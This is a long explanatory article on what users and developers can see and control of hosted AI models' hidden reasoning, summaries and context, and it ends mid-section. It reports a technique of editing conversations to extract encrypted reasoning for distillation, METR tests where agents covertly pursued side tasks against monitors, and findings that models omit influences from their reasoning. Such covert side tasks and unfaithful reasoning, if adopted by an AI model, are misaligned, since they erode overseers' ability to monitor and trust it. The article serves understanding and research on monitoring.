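# What users of hosted AI systems can see and control of hidden reasoning, summaries and context

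## What a hosted AI system produces and what reaches the user

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's servers, and people use it over the internet through the provider's own app or someone else's software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. Users often see little besides the answer, but producing it usually involves much more text, including instructions that a company placed before the question, notes from earlier conversations, search results, and sometimes pages of working that the model generated before it replied. Users can rarely read all of this text, and some of it is hidden even from the company whose software they are using.

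The provider is the company that runs the model on its own servers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A developer is a person or firm that builds a product on the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The user reads the answers or gives the system a task. A company can have more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, runs the model behind ChatGPT and also builds the product.

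Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word, and providers bill by the token. A model's context is everything it receives when it produces its next output, including the instructions, the conversation so far, any files, search results and whatever earlier reasoning the system has kept. The system prompt is the part of the context that a provider or developer writes and places before the user's message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, uses "system" only for OpenAI's own messages and calls an app builder's instructions "developer messages". Both are ordinarily called system prompts.

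Raw reasoning, also called chain of thought or thinking, is the full text that a model writes for itself before or between its visible outputs. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that it is plain text, which the model has learned to write into a scratchpad before its final answer. His example is gpt-oss, a family of models that OpenAI lets anyone download. When one of these models generates a marker that opens its "analysis" channel, a small program diverts the words that follow into a separate stream.

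Whoever runs that program can read the stream. For a downloaded model, that is the person who downloaded it, and for a hosted model, it is the provider. Developers who can read the stream may still not show it to users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to keep it from end users because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's own instructions.

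### One question, followed from end to end

Suppose a small firm sells a legal assistant built on a provider's API. A shop owner uploads her lease and asks whether she can leave a year early.

The firm's program assembles the request. It puts its system prompt first, perhaps telling the model to cite clause numbers, stay away from litigation and mention the firm's paid review service. It attaches stored memory, say a note from last month that the shop is a bakery and is behind on its rent. The model may have written that note itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* describes a model that creates and maintains "memory files" of key facts when a developer gives it access to local files. The program also lists the available tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a search over the lease. When the provider receives the request, it may add its own instructions. OpenAI acknowledges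 that developers may not know these messages exist or what they contain.

The model next generates its raw reasoning, which includes the text "Clause 14 seems to allow an early exit, but the notice period must be somewhere else." It then emits a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, to search the lease for "notice". The firm's program runs the search and returns the passage it finds.

At this point the firm must also send back the half-finished reasoning, or the model would continue without it. The large providers do not give the firm this reasoning in plain text. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, as of October 2026, each response carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The firm cannot read this copy, but its program stores it and returns it unchanged with the search result. Anthropic's server then decrypts it and puts the original reasoning back into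 the context. If Anthropic has left the readable part of the reasoning block empty, its server ignores anything the firm writes there, so the firm cannot add its own words to the reasoning.

The loop may run several times before the answer appears. If the firm has asked for a reasoning summary, the answer comes with a shorter text written from the raw reasoning. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. The firm decides whether any of this appears on the shop owner's screen.

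In the table below, a party can read a text if its systems receive that text in readable form.

| Text | Shop owner (user) | Legal software firm (developer) | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her question and the lease | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The firm's system prompt | Only if the firm shows it | Yes | Yes |
| The provider's added instructions | Only if the provider publishes them | Only if the provider publishes them | Yes |
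| Stored memory kept by the firm | Only if the firm shows it | Yes | Yes, once the firm sends it |
| Raw reasoning | No | No, but it holds an encrypted copy | Yes |
| Reasoning summary | Only if the firm shows it | On request, where the provider offers one | Yes |
| Tool calls and results | Only if the firm shows them | Yes, for tools that it runs | Yes |
| Answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI notes that a model in a developer's product cannot determine whether there is a separate end user, or how its messages relate to what that person sees. An answer can therefore refer back to a passage that never appeared on the user's screen.

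### Five questions to ask of any hidden text

The word "hidden" covers several conditions that are easy to run together. Five questions separate them:

1. Does anyone tell the user that the text exists?
2. Can the user read it?
3. Is what the user reads accurate?
4. Can anyone check it?
5. Can the user change it?

When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI truncates it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know that this happened or which parts the model still has.

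People can also know that a text exists and how long it is without seeing it. In a sample response in the GPT-5.5 edition of OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the usage record lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. The developer sees that count and pays for those tokens but does not receive the reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it is accurate. When Anthropic first showed users a model's raw reasoning, it warned in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) that its models very often made decisions based on factors they did not mention in that reasoning. Summaries can add further errors. One commenter in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, complained that the summaries of Gemini's reasoning were "often just plain wrong" because the smaller model writing them misread the original. This is one user's impression,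 but the explanation is plausible.

A provider can also report something accurate that the user cannot check. The count of 1,024 tokens above may be exactly right, but the developer cannot see the tokens to count them. Similarly, a user cannot check even an accurate summary while the original stays on the provider's servers.

If the legal software firm published its system prompt and let an outside auditor compare it with the requests the firm really sends, the shop owner could read the line about the paid review service and be confident that it was genuine. She still could not remove it, and under OpenAI's rules a developer's instructions outrank a user's when the two conflict.

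The answer to a later one of these questions can be yes even when the answer to an earlier one is no. For example, a developer can change a model's reasoning text by lowering the setting that controls how much the model reasons, even if they have never been able to read that text.

### Disclosure in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI set the pattern of hiding a model's raw reasoning with o1, released on September 12, 2024 and trained to produce a long chain of thought before it responds. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company announced that users would see a model-generated summary instead of the raw text. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. OpenAI said it was partly making up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the reasoning in the answer.

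Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about building with language models, objected the same day. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), he pointed out that ChatGPT users at least saw summarized steps, while developers on the API paid for reasoning tokens they could not see. OpenAI suggested budgeting about 25,000 of these tokens for prompts suited to the new models. Willison wrote that running a complex prompt and having key details of its evaluation hidden from him felt like "a big step backwards".

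In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Its reasoning was also open to read, but not everyone found the reasoning useful. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that R1 produced thirty pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, and also displayed the raw text of its reasoning. Anthropic argued that seeing the reasoning would make the answers easier to understand and check, but it called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider the decision for later models. From the beginning, in rare cases where the reasoning touched on subjects such as dangerous weapons, Anthropic encrypted that part and showed a notice that the rest was not available.

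For new models, the preview lasted three months. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released the Claude 4 models with summaries of their reasoning. Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) quotes the company as saying the change would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models". Anthropic said that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need condensing and that the rest would appear in full. Customers who wanted all the raw text could ask its sales staff for a "Developer Mode". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which remained available, still returned its full reasoning, according to Anthropic's developer documentation of the time.

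### The reaction to Google's change

Google made its own switch that same week, at its I/O conference, and met much louder opposition. Until then, people using Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, could read the model's full reasoning as it streamed. Google replaced it with summaries. In the post *Massive Regression*, Ji_LingXuan called the change a "fundamental downgrade" and asked Google for an explanation. The post received 107 likes. A Google employee replied that AI Studio would now present summaries and invited people to describe their uses for the raw text. Several of them took this as an insult.

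Commenters most often described using the reasoning text for debugging. Near the start of its reasoning, the model would restate what it understood the user to be asking, so a developer could spot a misreading immediately and rewrite the prompt. Another commenter used the text to judge which parts of a long exchange were still helping and which were dead ends to delete. Several valued its bluntness, because the model might write in its reasoning that the user was plainly wrong but give a polite answer. One person needed to see that the model was following custom instructions in every response, and had cancelled a subscription over the change. Another pointed out that nobody could verify the token count on a bill without the text. A few also said the answers had got worse.

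Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied at length in *Massive Regression*. He denied that the change affected the answers, because the model still reasoned in full and the summary was "purely cosmetic". He also pointed out that Google had removed raw reasoning from the API months earlier and left it in AI Studio for developers' sake, which the protesters had mostly overlooked. For programs that called the API, a summary was therefore more than they had been getting. He wrote that very few people read the reasoning in the consumer app. He accepted that developers had a good case and called the return of raw text to AI Studio "something we can explore". In the same thread, a product manager for the Gemini API promised early notice of future changes and asked for help choosing the right level of detail for the summaries, but neither manager promised to restore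 the raw text.

The protest is hard to weigh because people who post on a developer forum are not a representative sample of Gemini's users, and Kilpatrick gave no figure for his "very small" share. The two accounts are compatible, since few people could have read the reasoning while those few built their working methods around it. Kambhampati argued to VentureBeat that such text may be a poor guide to how a model reaches its answer, however much it resembles a person's rough work. The forum posts are still good evidence that developers could write better prompts with the text than without it, even if it wasn't a true record of the model's workings.

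### No reasoning text by default in 2026

Anthropic went further in 2026 by making reasoning summaries opt-in. Up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, a developer who turned reasoning on received a readable summary unless they asked for none. With Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, the API returned no reasoning text unless the developer requested a summary. Opus 4.7 has the same default and was available by April 16, 2026, when Willison added support for it to his software (*llm-anthropic 0.25*, 2026). Opus 4.8 and all the Claude 5 models in Anthropic's guide of October 2026 also have this default.

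Most people who read Claude's reasoning in May 2025 saw the original text, but by October 2026, according to the guide, any reasoning displayed is a summary, and no display setting returns the raw version. Anthropic's newer models return no reasoning text by default, which Anthropic says lets the visible answer start streaming sooner. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning either way. OpenAI's API also omits summaries unless a developer requests them. Users of a product built on either company's newer models therefore see a summary of the reasoning only if the developer has requested one and chosen to display it.

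## What can be obtained of a model's reasoning, and what can be adjusted

Developers can request a summary of a model's reasoning, set how much the model reasons, and choose whether it keeps its earlier reasoning for later requests. None of these settings returns the raw reasoning text from a current Claude or OpenAI model. Unless another date is given, the settings described here are those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's developer guides as of November 2026.

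### Four kinds of text

A single task can produce four kinds of text. The lease example involved three: raw reasoning, a reasoning summary and an encrypted reasoning block. The fourth is progress updates, which the model may write for whoever is watching it work, such as "Found the exit clause. Now looking for the notice period."

Progress updates are the newest of the four at Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 and several later models can write one before each tool call, describing what they have just found and what they will do next. Anthropic shortens these updates too, usually to a sentence or two, but the model gets the full version back when the developer's program returns the block. Developers cannot count on receiving updates regularly, because these models write fewer of them at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls.

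OpenAI's models can also send messages while they work. OpenAI recommends that developers using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 label these messages "commentary" and the finished reply "final_answer". If a program omits the labels when it sends the conversation back, the model may treat an opening remark as the final answer and stop early.

A progress update is more like a notice of what the model will do next than a view of its reasoning. It can be true and useful but still leave out why the model chose that step.

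### How an encrypted block travels

The encrypted block lets a model continue its reasoning after a tool call. Without it, the model's context in the lease example would include the search for "notice", but not the reason for the search or the plan for using the answer. When the firm's program returns the block, Anthropic's server also checks that Claude generated it.

Anthropic requires developers to return every reasoning block, complete and in order, during a series of tool calls. Once the model has finished its response, they may leave out old blocks, although Anthropic recommends sending everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 lose their earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, while Opus 4.5 and most later models keep it. The retained reasoning is later billed as input, and it can fill part of the context in a long conversation even though neither the developer nor the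 user can read it. Developers can tell the API to clear old reasoning, but they have to choose what to clear without seeing it.

Developers who let OpenAI store their conversations have a simpler option. Their program sends the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI retrieves the reasoning from its own storage. Encrypted blocks are for developers who have turned storage off or whose organization has an agreement that OpenAI will retain no data. In June 2026, OpenAI still required these developers to ask for the block in every request. By November it sent the block automatically.

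OpenAI also lets developers choose whether some models use reasoning from earlier turns or only from the current one. GPT-5.6 models use reasoning from all available turns by default, and older models use it only from the current turn. The response indicates which mode the model used, so developers can check this without reading any reasoning.

### Why the provider may reject or discard a block

Encryption alone has not always kept the reasoning secret. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page from December 2026, a person could edit the conversation before an encrypted reasoning block and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. Anthropic describes such editing as a common technique in distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to imitate its abilities. The company says distillers often work at industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts.

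Anthropic responded by tying each block to the conversation that produced it. When a developer sends a block back, the API now compares the system prompt, tools and messages before it with the originals. If they differ, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks dropped. The check covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there.

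If the legal software firm deletes the shop owner's bank details from an earlier search result before sending the next request, that edit would fail the check on a new account. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses and offers other ways to make some of them. It expects that programs that condense older messages themselves will be the most common kind to need rewriting. Dropping the blocks keeps a program running, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase output tokens, presumably because the model has to redo its reasoning.

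OpenAI has similar checks, but when a request fails one, OpenAI removes the reasoning and lets the request continue. The developer can find out why from the response. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI removes reasoning if the developer has rewritten something earlier in the conversation, such as a tool result. Deleting a whole item does not by itself trigger this check. OpenAI also removes reasoning from these models if the code identifying the end user has changed. If the firm gave each customer a separate code, it could not reuse reasoning from the shop owner's conversation in another customer's.

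Similarly, on Anthropic's Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, an encrypted block works only in the account that created it or a linked one. If someone sends a block from an unlinked account, the API drops it without returning an error. Anthropic says this rule makes distillation harder and protects private information. People who share a transcript cannot read its encrypted blocks, so they might disclose something without knowing it.

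### Switching models can erase the reasoning

Both companies also restrict which models can use a block. The table shows the rules for recent Claude models on Anthropic's own API. Some of these combinations do not work on other companies' cloud platforms.

| Model continuing the conversation | Reads reasoning from | Does not read reasoning from |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Each other, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | None of the other models in this table |
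| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Each other, Opus 5.5, earlier models except Mythos Preview | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | Any Fable or Mythos model |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | Opus 5, Opus 5.5, any Fable or Mythos model |
| Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Haiku 4.5 and earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models | Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, any Fable or Mythos model |

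Reasoning mostly transfers from less capable models to more capable ones. A developer who starts a job on Opus 5.5 and moves it to Fable 5.1 keeps the reasoning. If they move from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the new model receives the conversation but none of the earlier reasoning, and the API returns no error. Anthropic says it restricts transfers to less capable models because their safeguards are weaker, as another defense against distillation.

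OpenAI gives the same reason for removing reasoning when a developer switches to another model family or a less capable model. One passage in its guide says that GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna can reuse each other's reasoning, but another says that moving to a less capable member of the family removes it. The two passages conflict about a switch from Sol, the most capable of the three, to Luna. A developer would have to try the switch and check the response for a removal notice.

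### What Anthropic's display setting changes

Anthropic's "display" setting has three values. With "summarized", the developer receives a summary of the reasoning and the text of any progress updates, with nothing to distinguish the two. With "omitted", the reasoning and the updates are both blank. With "updates", which is in beta, the reasoning is blank but the progress updates are readable. Anthropic suggests "updates" for products that show the user a status line at each step.

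"Omitted" is the default on Anthropic's newer models. The older models that return a summary by default, up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, also give the first few lines of their reasoning in more detail, which Anthropic describes as especially helpful for improving prompts. The developers who objected to Google's change in May 2025 had valued the opening lines for the same purpose. Claude Mythos Preview summarizes from the first token, so its summaries lack this detailed opening.

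A developer who sees no reasoning text needs to know why it is missing, and the format of the response usually gives the answer:

- A reasoning block with an empty text field normally means that the display setting has hidden the text.
- A block labeled "redacted_thinking" means that Anthropic has withheld part of the reasoning for safety. It contains encrypted data and no readable text, whatever the display setting.
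- If there is no reasoning block at all, the model did not reason before that response. It may have judged the request too simple, or reasoning may have been off.

If a program changes the reasoning setting between a tool call and its result, the API turns reasoning off for that request without reporting an error. A program that saves only blocks labeled "thinking" will discard redacted blocks, so the next request in a series of tool calls will be missing part of the model's reasoning.

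### Turning reasoning off

Developers may want to switch reasoning off because it costs money and delays the answer. On Anthropic's most capable models they cannot.

| Claude models | Can the developer turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| All Fable and Mythos models, Opus 5.5 | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Only the reasoning before the answer, and only at high effort or below |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
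| Sonnet 5 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models in the guide | Yes, and it is off by default |

Even a model whose reasoning cannot be turned off answers some requests without reasoning. The model decides for each request whether reasoning would help, and a simple factual question may not need it.

Turning reasoning off can have side effects. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 then sometimes writes a tool call as ordinary text or includes internal formatting tags in its answer. Haiku 5.5 may skip a necessary tool call if the developer has also asked for output in JSON, a structured data format.

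Developers using OpenAI's models turn reasoning off by setting effort to its lowest level, "none". The GPT-5.6 models support this setting, but according to OpenAI's general guide, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not. At both companies, then, developers who want the strongest models have to accept some reasoning that they cannot read.

### Changing the amount of reasoning

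The main control over the amount of reasoning is the effort setting. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* (October 2026 edition) describes five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. At low effort, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks. At max, it reasons most readily, and only the cap on the whole response limits the length of its reasoning. The default is high on most models and medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

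These levels guide the model but do not guarantee any particular amount of reasoning. During a series of tool calls, Claude usually does most of its reasoning at the beginning and may skip it on later steps, even at the max level. A developer who needs a firm limit has to cap the total output, which includes both the reasoning and the answer. If the cap is too low, the model can use it up on reasoning and leave the answer unfinished. OpenAI warns that a developer can even pay for a response with no visible text.

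Developers can also ask a model in plain words to reason more or less. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage reasoning, or "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage it. The second phrase does not work reliably on Haiku 5.5. Anthropic advises testing such wording on a sample of real requests before adopting it, because small differences in phrasing can matter.

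According to Anthropic's guide of September 2026, developers using the older Claude models Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 set a reasoning budget of at least 1,024 tokens. The budget is a target, so the model may use less. When a budget is set, these models reason on every request, whereas newer ones can answer without reasoning.

OpenAI's effort levels run from "none" to "max", but each model accepts only some of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a "pro" mode, in which the model does more work on a hard task and uses more tokens. On supported GPT-6 models, a developer can change the effort partway through a conversation, but the effort field in the response will still show the original setting. For example, it would still show "low" after a switch from low to high.

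The effort setting changes the reasoning without revealing any of it. Suppose the legal software firm sends Claude the same lease question twice, first at low effort and then at max, with display set to "omitted" both times. The second response will probably take longer and use more reasoning tokens, and its answer may be better. The firm can see how many tokens went into the reasoning (312 of 348 output tokens in one sample response from Anthropic), but the reasoning field will be empty both times. Changing display to "summarized" at the same effort setting would give the firm a summary without changing how much the model reasons.

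### Asking the model to put its reasoning in the answer

Before providers built summaries into their APIs, developers could ask a model to write out its reasoning. Many prompts still include a section for the model to fill in before it answers. Several newer Claude models may now refuse requests like this.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (November 2026 edition) lists the prompts that usually cause a refusal. They include prompts that ask for a "thinking" or "scratchpad" section in the answer, a field named "reasoning" in structured output, or the model's private notes. An automatic classifier declines the request and labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". The models with this safeguard include Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5.

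The person who sees the refusal may have done nothing to cause it. Suppose the legal software firm's program asks Claude to return each answer about a lease with two fields, "answer" and "reasoning", so that a paralegal can check the work. The shop owner types an ordinary question and gets a refusal because of a field name she cannot see. The wording that triggers the refusal could also be in the system prompt or a tool description, and in each case only the firm can fix it.

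The firm can still ask the model for a short justification, the evidence behind a result or a summary of the actions it took, since Anthropic allows these requests. The paralegal could ask which clauses support the answer. This may be more useful for checking a lease than pages of the model's working, because she can look up the clauses herself. But the model writes this explanation separately for the reader, and it may not describe how the model arrived at the answer. Anthropic directs developers who want to see the reasoning itself to the reasoning summary.

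When Claude refuses some kinds of request, Anthropic can automatically retry them on a different model. But it recommends no substitute model for requests refused as reasoning extraction, and tells developers to change the prompt. If the reworded request still fails, they can contact support.

Anthropic has also started charging for these refusals. In June 2026, according to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal that arrived before any output was free and did not count against the developer's usage limits. By November, reasoning-extraction refusals cost the same as any other request and counted against those limits. Anthropic says that charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards and that it measures few false positives in this category. It gives no error rate there, so a developer cannot tell how often harmless prompts like the firm's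 are refused.

Similar requests can have different results under this rule. A developer can tell Claude to think hard, and the model will often reason more, but the API may refuse if the developer also tells it to write those thoughts in the answer.

### When an OpenAI summary does not arrive

An organization may have to verify its identity before its developers can get reasoning summaries from OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI says this is to ensure safe deployment. Developers can request a "concise" or "detailed" summary, or use "auto", which selects the most detailed summary available for the model.

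A more detailed reasoning summary does not necessarily contain more information. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model asked for the capital of France answers in one short sentence. The summary of its reasoning is several sentences long, and in it the model describes the question as straightforward and considers mentioning the city's history and art.

Requesting a summary does not always produce one. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that the concise setting had stopped returning any text. A reply conceded that OpenAI's documentation seemed inconsistent. The reference page listed all three settings without restriction, but the reasoning guide said different models support different ones. One report cannot establish how common the problem was, but it gives developers a reason to test the setting on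 the exact model they plan to use, since a blank summary might mean that the model does not support the setting or that something has broken.

### The two providers compared

The table summarizes what a developer could obtain and change through each company's API in November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | No display setting returns it | Not available |
| Reasoning summary | On request, or by default on older models | On request, on models that support it; may require identity verification |
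| Default on newer models | Reasoning blocks with no readable text | No summary |
| Encrypted reasoning | Included with each reasoning block | Included when OpenAI does not store the response |
| Off switch | None on Fable, Mythos and Opus 5.5; limited on some others | Available on GPT-5.6; unavailable on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 models |
| Effort control | Low to max on newer models; token budgets on some older ones | None to max, depending on the model |

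Google, too, had withdrawn the raw text by late May 2025.

### What people using an app can change

Someone using a finished app, like the shop owner, gets only the controls its maker has built in. Claude Code, Anthropic's program for handing coding tasks to Claude, lets users see summaries of the model's reasoning by setting "showThinkingSummaries" to true in the program's settings file. In a 2026 comment on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, bcherny, writing for Anthropic, explained that the program had begun to hide the reasoning because "most people don't look at it". Hiding it also made responses faster, because Anthropic did not need to produce summaries. According to bcherny, the change has no effect on how the model reasons.

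Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Claude.ai manage encrypted blocks for their users, but users may still notice the effects. According to Anthropic, if someone switches accounts in the middle of a Claude Code session, the next response will be slower and use more tokens. The old account's reasoning is not readable from the new account, so the model has to continue without it.

### Ways to obtain the raw text

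In October 2025, Anthropic still told customers in its documentation to contact its sales team "in rare cases" where they needed the full reasoning of a Claude 4 model. It is unclear whether any customer can still get the full reasoning this way, or what Anthropic required of those who did. By November 2026, Anthropic's guide no longer listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had returned its full reasoning to every developer.

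The dependable way to get raw reasoning is to run a downloadable model such as gpt-oss. Without needing a provider's permission, the operator receives the reasoning as plain text and can save it, search it or edit it before the model continues. The operator's program can also put the text back into the context after each tool call, so the operator does not need an encrypted block.

If the legal software firm moved its assistant to gpt-oss, it could read every line of reasoning the model wrote about the lease. But the firm could not learn from this how GPT-6 Astra or Claude would have handled the same clause.

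## Whether the reasoning text shown matches the work done

Suppose the legal software firm starts showing the shop owner a reasoning summary beside each answer about her lease. The summary may not accurately describe the raw reasoning, and the raw reasoning may not accurately describe how the model arrived at its answer. If she asks "How did you work that out?", the model writes a new explanation after the fact, which can differ from both the summary and the raw reasoning.

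Summary fidelity is how accurately the summary reports the raw reasoning, and faithfulness is how accurately that reasoning reports what produced the answer. The reply to her question is an account the model gives afterward, and testing it requires some other record of what the model did.

| Text that may be inaccurate | What a tester compares it with | Who can make the comparison |
|---|---|---|
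| Reasoning summary | Raw reasoning | The provider |
| Raw reasoning | The model's answers after a change to the question or the reasoning, or its internal calculations | The provider, or anyone running a downloadable model |
| Later account | Raw reasoning, internal calculations or a log of the model's actions | The provider; users and developers can use any actions they can see |

### An accurate summary of misleading reasoning, and the reverse

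The shop owner mentions in her message that the landlord's agent told her she could not leave before March. The model answers "March". Its raw reasoning calculates that date from the notice period in clause 14, and the summary reports the calculation correctly. The firm then reruns the request several times without the agent's remark, and the model answers "January" every time. The lease is the same, so the remark must have affected the answer. The summary accurately reported the reasoning, but the reasoning was not an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, because it omitted the remark.

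On another day, the model reasons that clause 14 allows an early exit only if the rent is up to date. It has the stored note about the tenant's arrears, so it concludes that she must pay first. When the firm removes the note, the conclusion changes as expected, which suggests the reasoning was faithful this time. But the summary reads "Found that clause 14 lets the tenant leave early with notice", which omits the most important condition. If she relied on it, she might give notice before she was entitled to.

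She could not see either error on her screen. The firm cannot read the raw reasoning, but it could find the first error by changing the input. Someone would have to read the raw reasoning to find the second.

### Little outside evidence about summaries

Very few people outside the providers have been able to read both the full reasoning and its summary. In June 2025, the Social Science Research Council wrote in *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* that no tools existed to assess how faithful summaries were to the full reasoning. Outsiders have only slightly more means of checking this now.

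*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing the summaries providers display with the hidden reasoning. The researchers recovered hidden reasoning and found it more detailed than the summaries. They had no original to check it against, so they could not confirm that they had recovered it word for word. On 120 programming problems, however, the length of the recovered text was usually close to the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported.

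This comparison shows that summaries leave things out, as they are meant to. It does not establish how often a summary contradicts the reasoning or omits something as important as the condition about unpaid rent.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) also provides some indirect evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had AI agents try to complete side tasks in secret while other models, acting as monitors, tried to catch them. When the agent was GPT-5, letting the monitor read the agent's raw reasoning, which OpenAI had given METR for that test, raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. When the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR had only summarized reasoning, and the improvement was much smaller.

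METR says this may be partly because the summaries left out the incriminating parts of the reasoning, but points out that monitors caught Claude Sonnet 4.5 very often even without its reasoning, so there was less room to improve. A cleaner test would give the monitor one model's raw reasoning in some trials and summaries of the same reasoning in others. Only the provider, or someone with its permission, could run that test on a current Claude or OpenAI model.

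A provider could settle much of the uncertainty with a fairly ordinary audit, in which people compare each statement in a random sample of summaries with the raw text. The provider could then publish how many statements were wrong and how many important points were missing. No provider appears to have published such figures.

### Testing whether the reasoning produced the answer

Researchers know more about faithfulness, partly because anyone can read and edit the reasoning of a downloadable model. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four common tests:

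- Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If the answer is the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning. If the model was relying on that text, its answer should change.
- Rephrase the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the model still gives the same answer, it did not need what the reasoning said.

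All but the first require someone to change the reasoning before the model continues. Developers cannot do this with the encrypted blocks that Anthropic and OpenAI return.

Another approach is to introduce something that influences a model's answer and check whether its reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic tested DeepSeek R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way, by including hints about the answers in questions and examining cases in which a model used a hint. According to NDTV, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. A person reading Claude's full reasoning would therefore usually have missed the hint's influence.

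Anthropic concluded that such models "very often hide their true thought processes". The word "hide" suggests intent, which the percentages can't establish. A model might leave out a hint because its training discouraged mentioning it, or because the hint affected the answer without entering the written reasoning. Either way, someone relying on the text misses the same information.

These percentages describe two models from early 2025 and should not be applied to their successors. *Lie to Me* (2026) criticizes earlier faithfulness studies for each covering at most two to four models. The hint test also measures only one kind of failure, which is leaving a cause out of the reasoning. The calculation that the model did write down may still have contributed to the answer.

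*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often individual reasoning steps were necessary to the answer in 16 models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary, and the study calls such reasoning "decorative". Results for models trained specifically to reason depended heavily on the task. For two DeepSeek-R1 models, 36% to 40% of steps were necessary when they judged whether a text was positive or negative, compared with 91% to 93% in grade-school mathematics. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of steps were necessary in the mathematics.

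A model can score low even when it used the reasoning it wrote. If it checks the same calculation twice, for example, removing either check may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used both. But redundancy alone doesn't easily explain why the same DeepSeek models needed so much more of their reasoning for mathematics. A model can probably judge a short review without writing out its reasoning, but multi-step arithmetic is harder to do that way.

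The case for reading a model's reasoning depends largely on how hard the task is. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other institutions, Korbak and colleagues (2025) accept that the reasoning text is imperfect evidence, but argue that it is still informative when a task is so hard that the model has to write down its working to complete it. On an easy task, the model can reach its answer some other way and produce the text anyway.

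Even reasoning that the model needs can be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on grade-school mathematics problems that allowed the reasoning to be checked as well as the answer. Models often gave correct answers with invalid reasoning, and did so more often on harder problems. Nobody had pressed these models to conceal anything, and no monitor was watching them. So if the shop owner gets the right date, that is only weak evidence that the calculation beside it is sound.

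### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI's recent studies examine a related property, monitorability, which is how well someone can identify particular features of a model's behavior, such as an intention to cause harm. In most of these tests, the monitor, a person or program, reads the raw reasoning. Reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful, because it could omit most of what led to a harmful action and still contain a sentence that reveals the plan.

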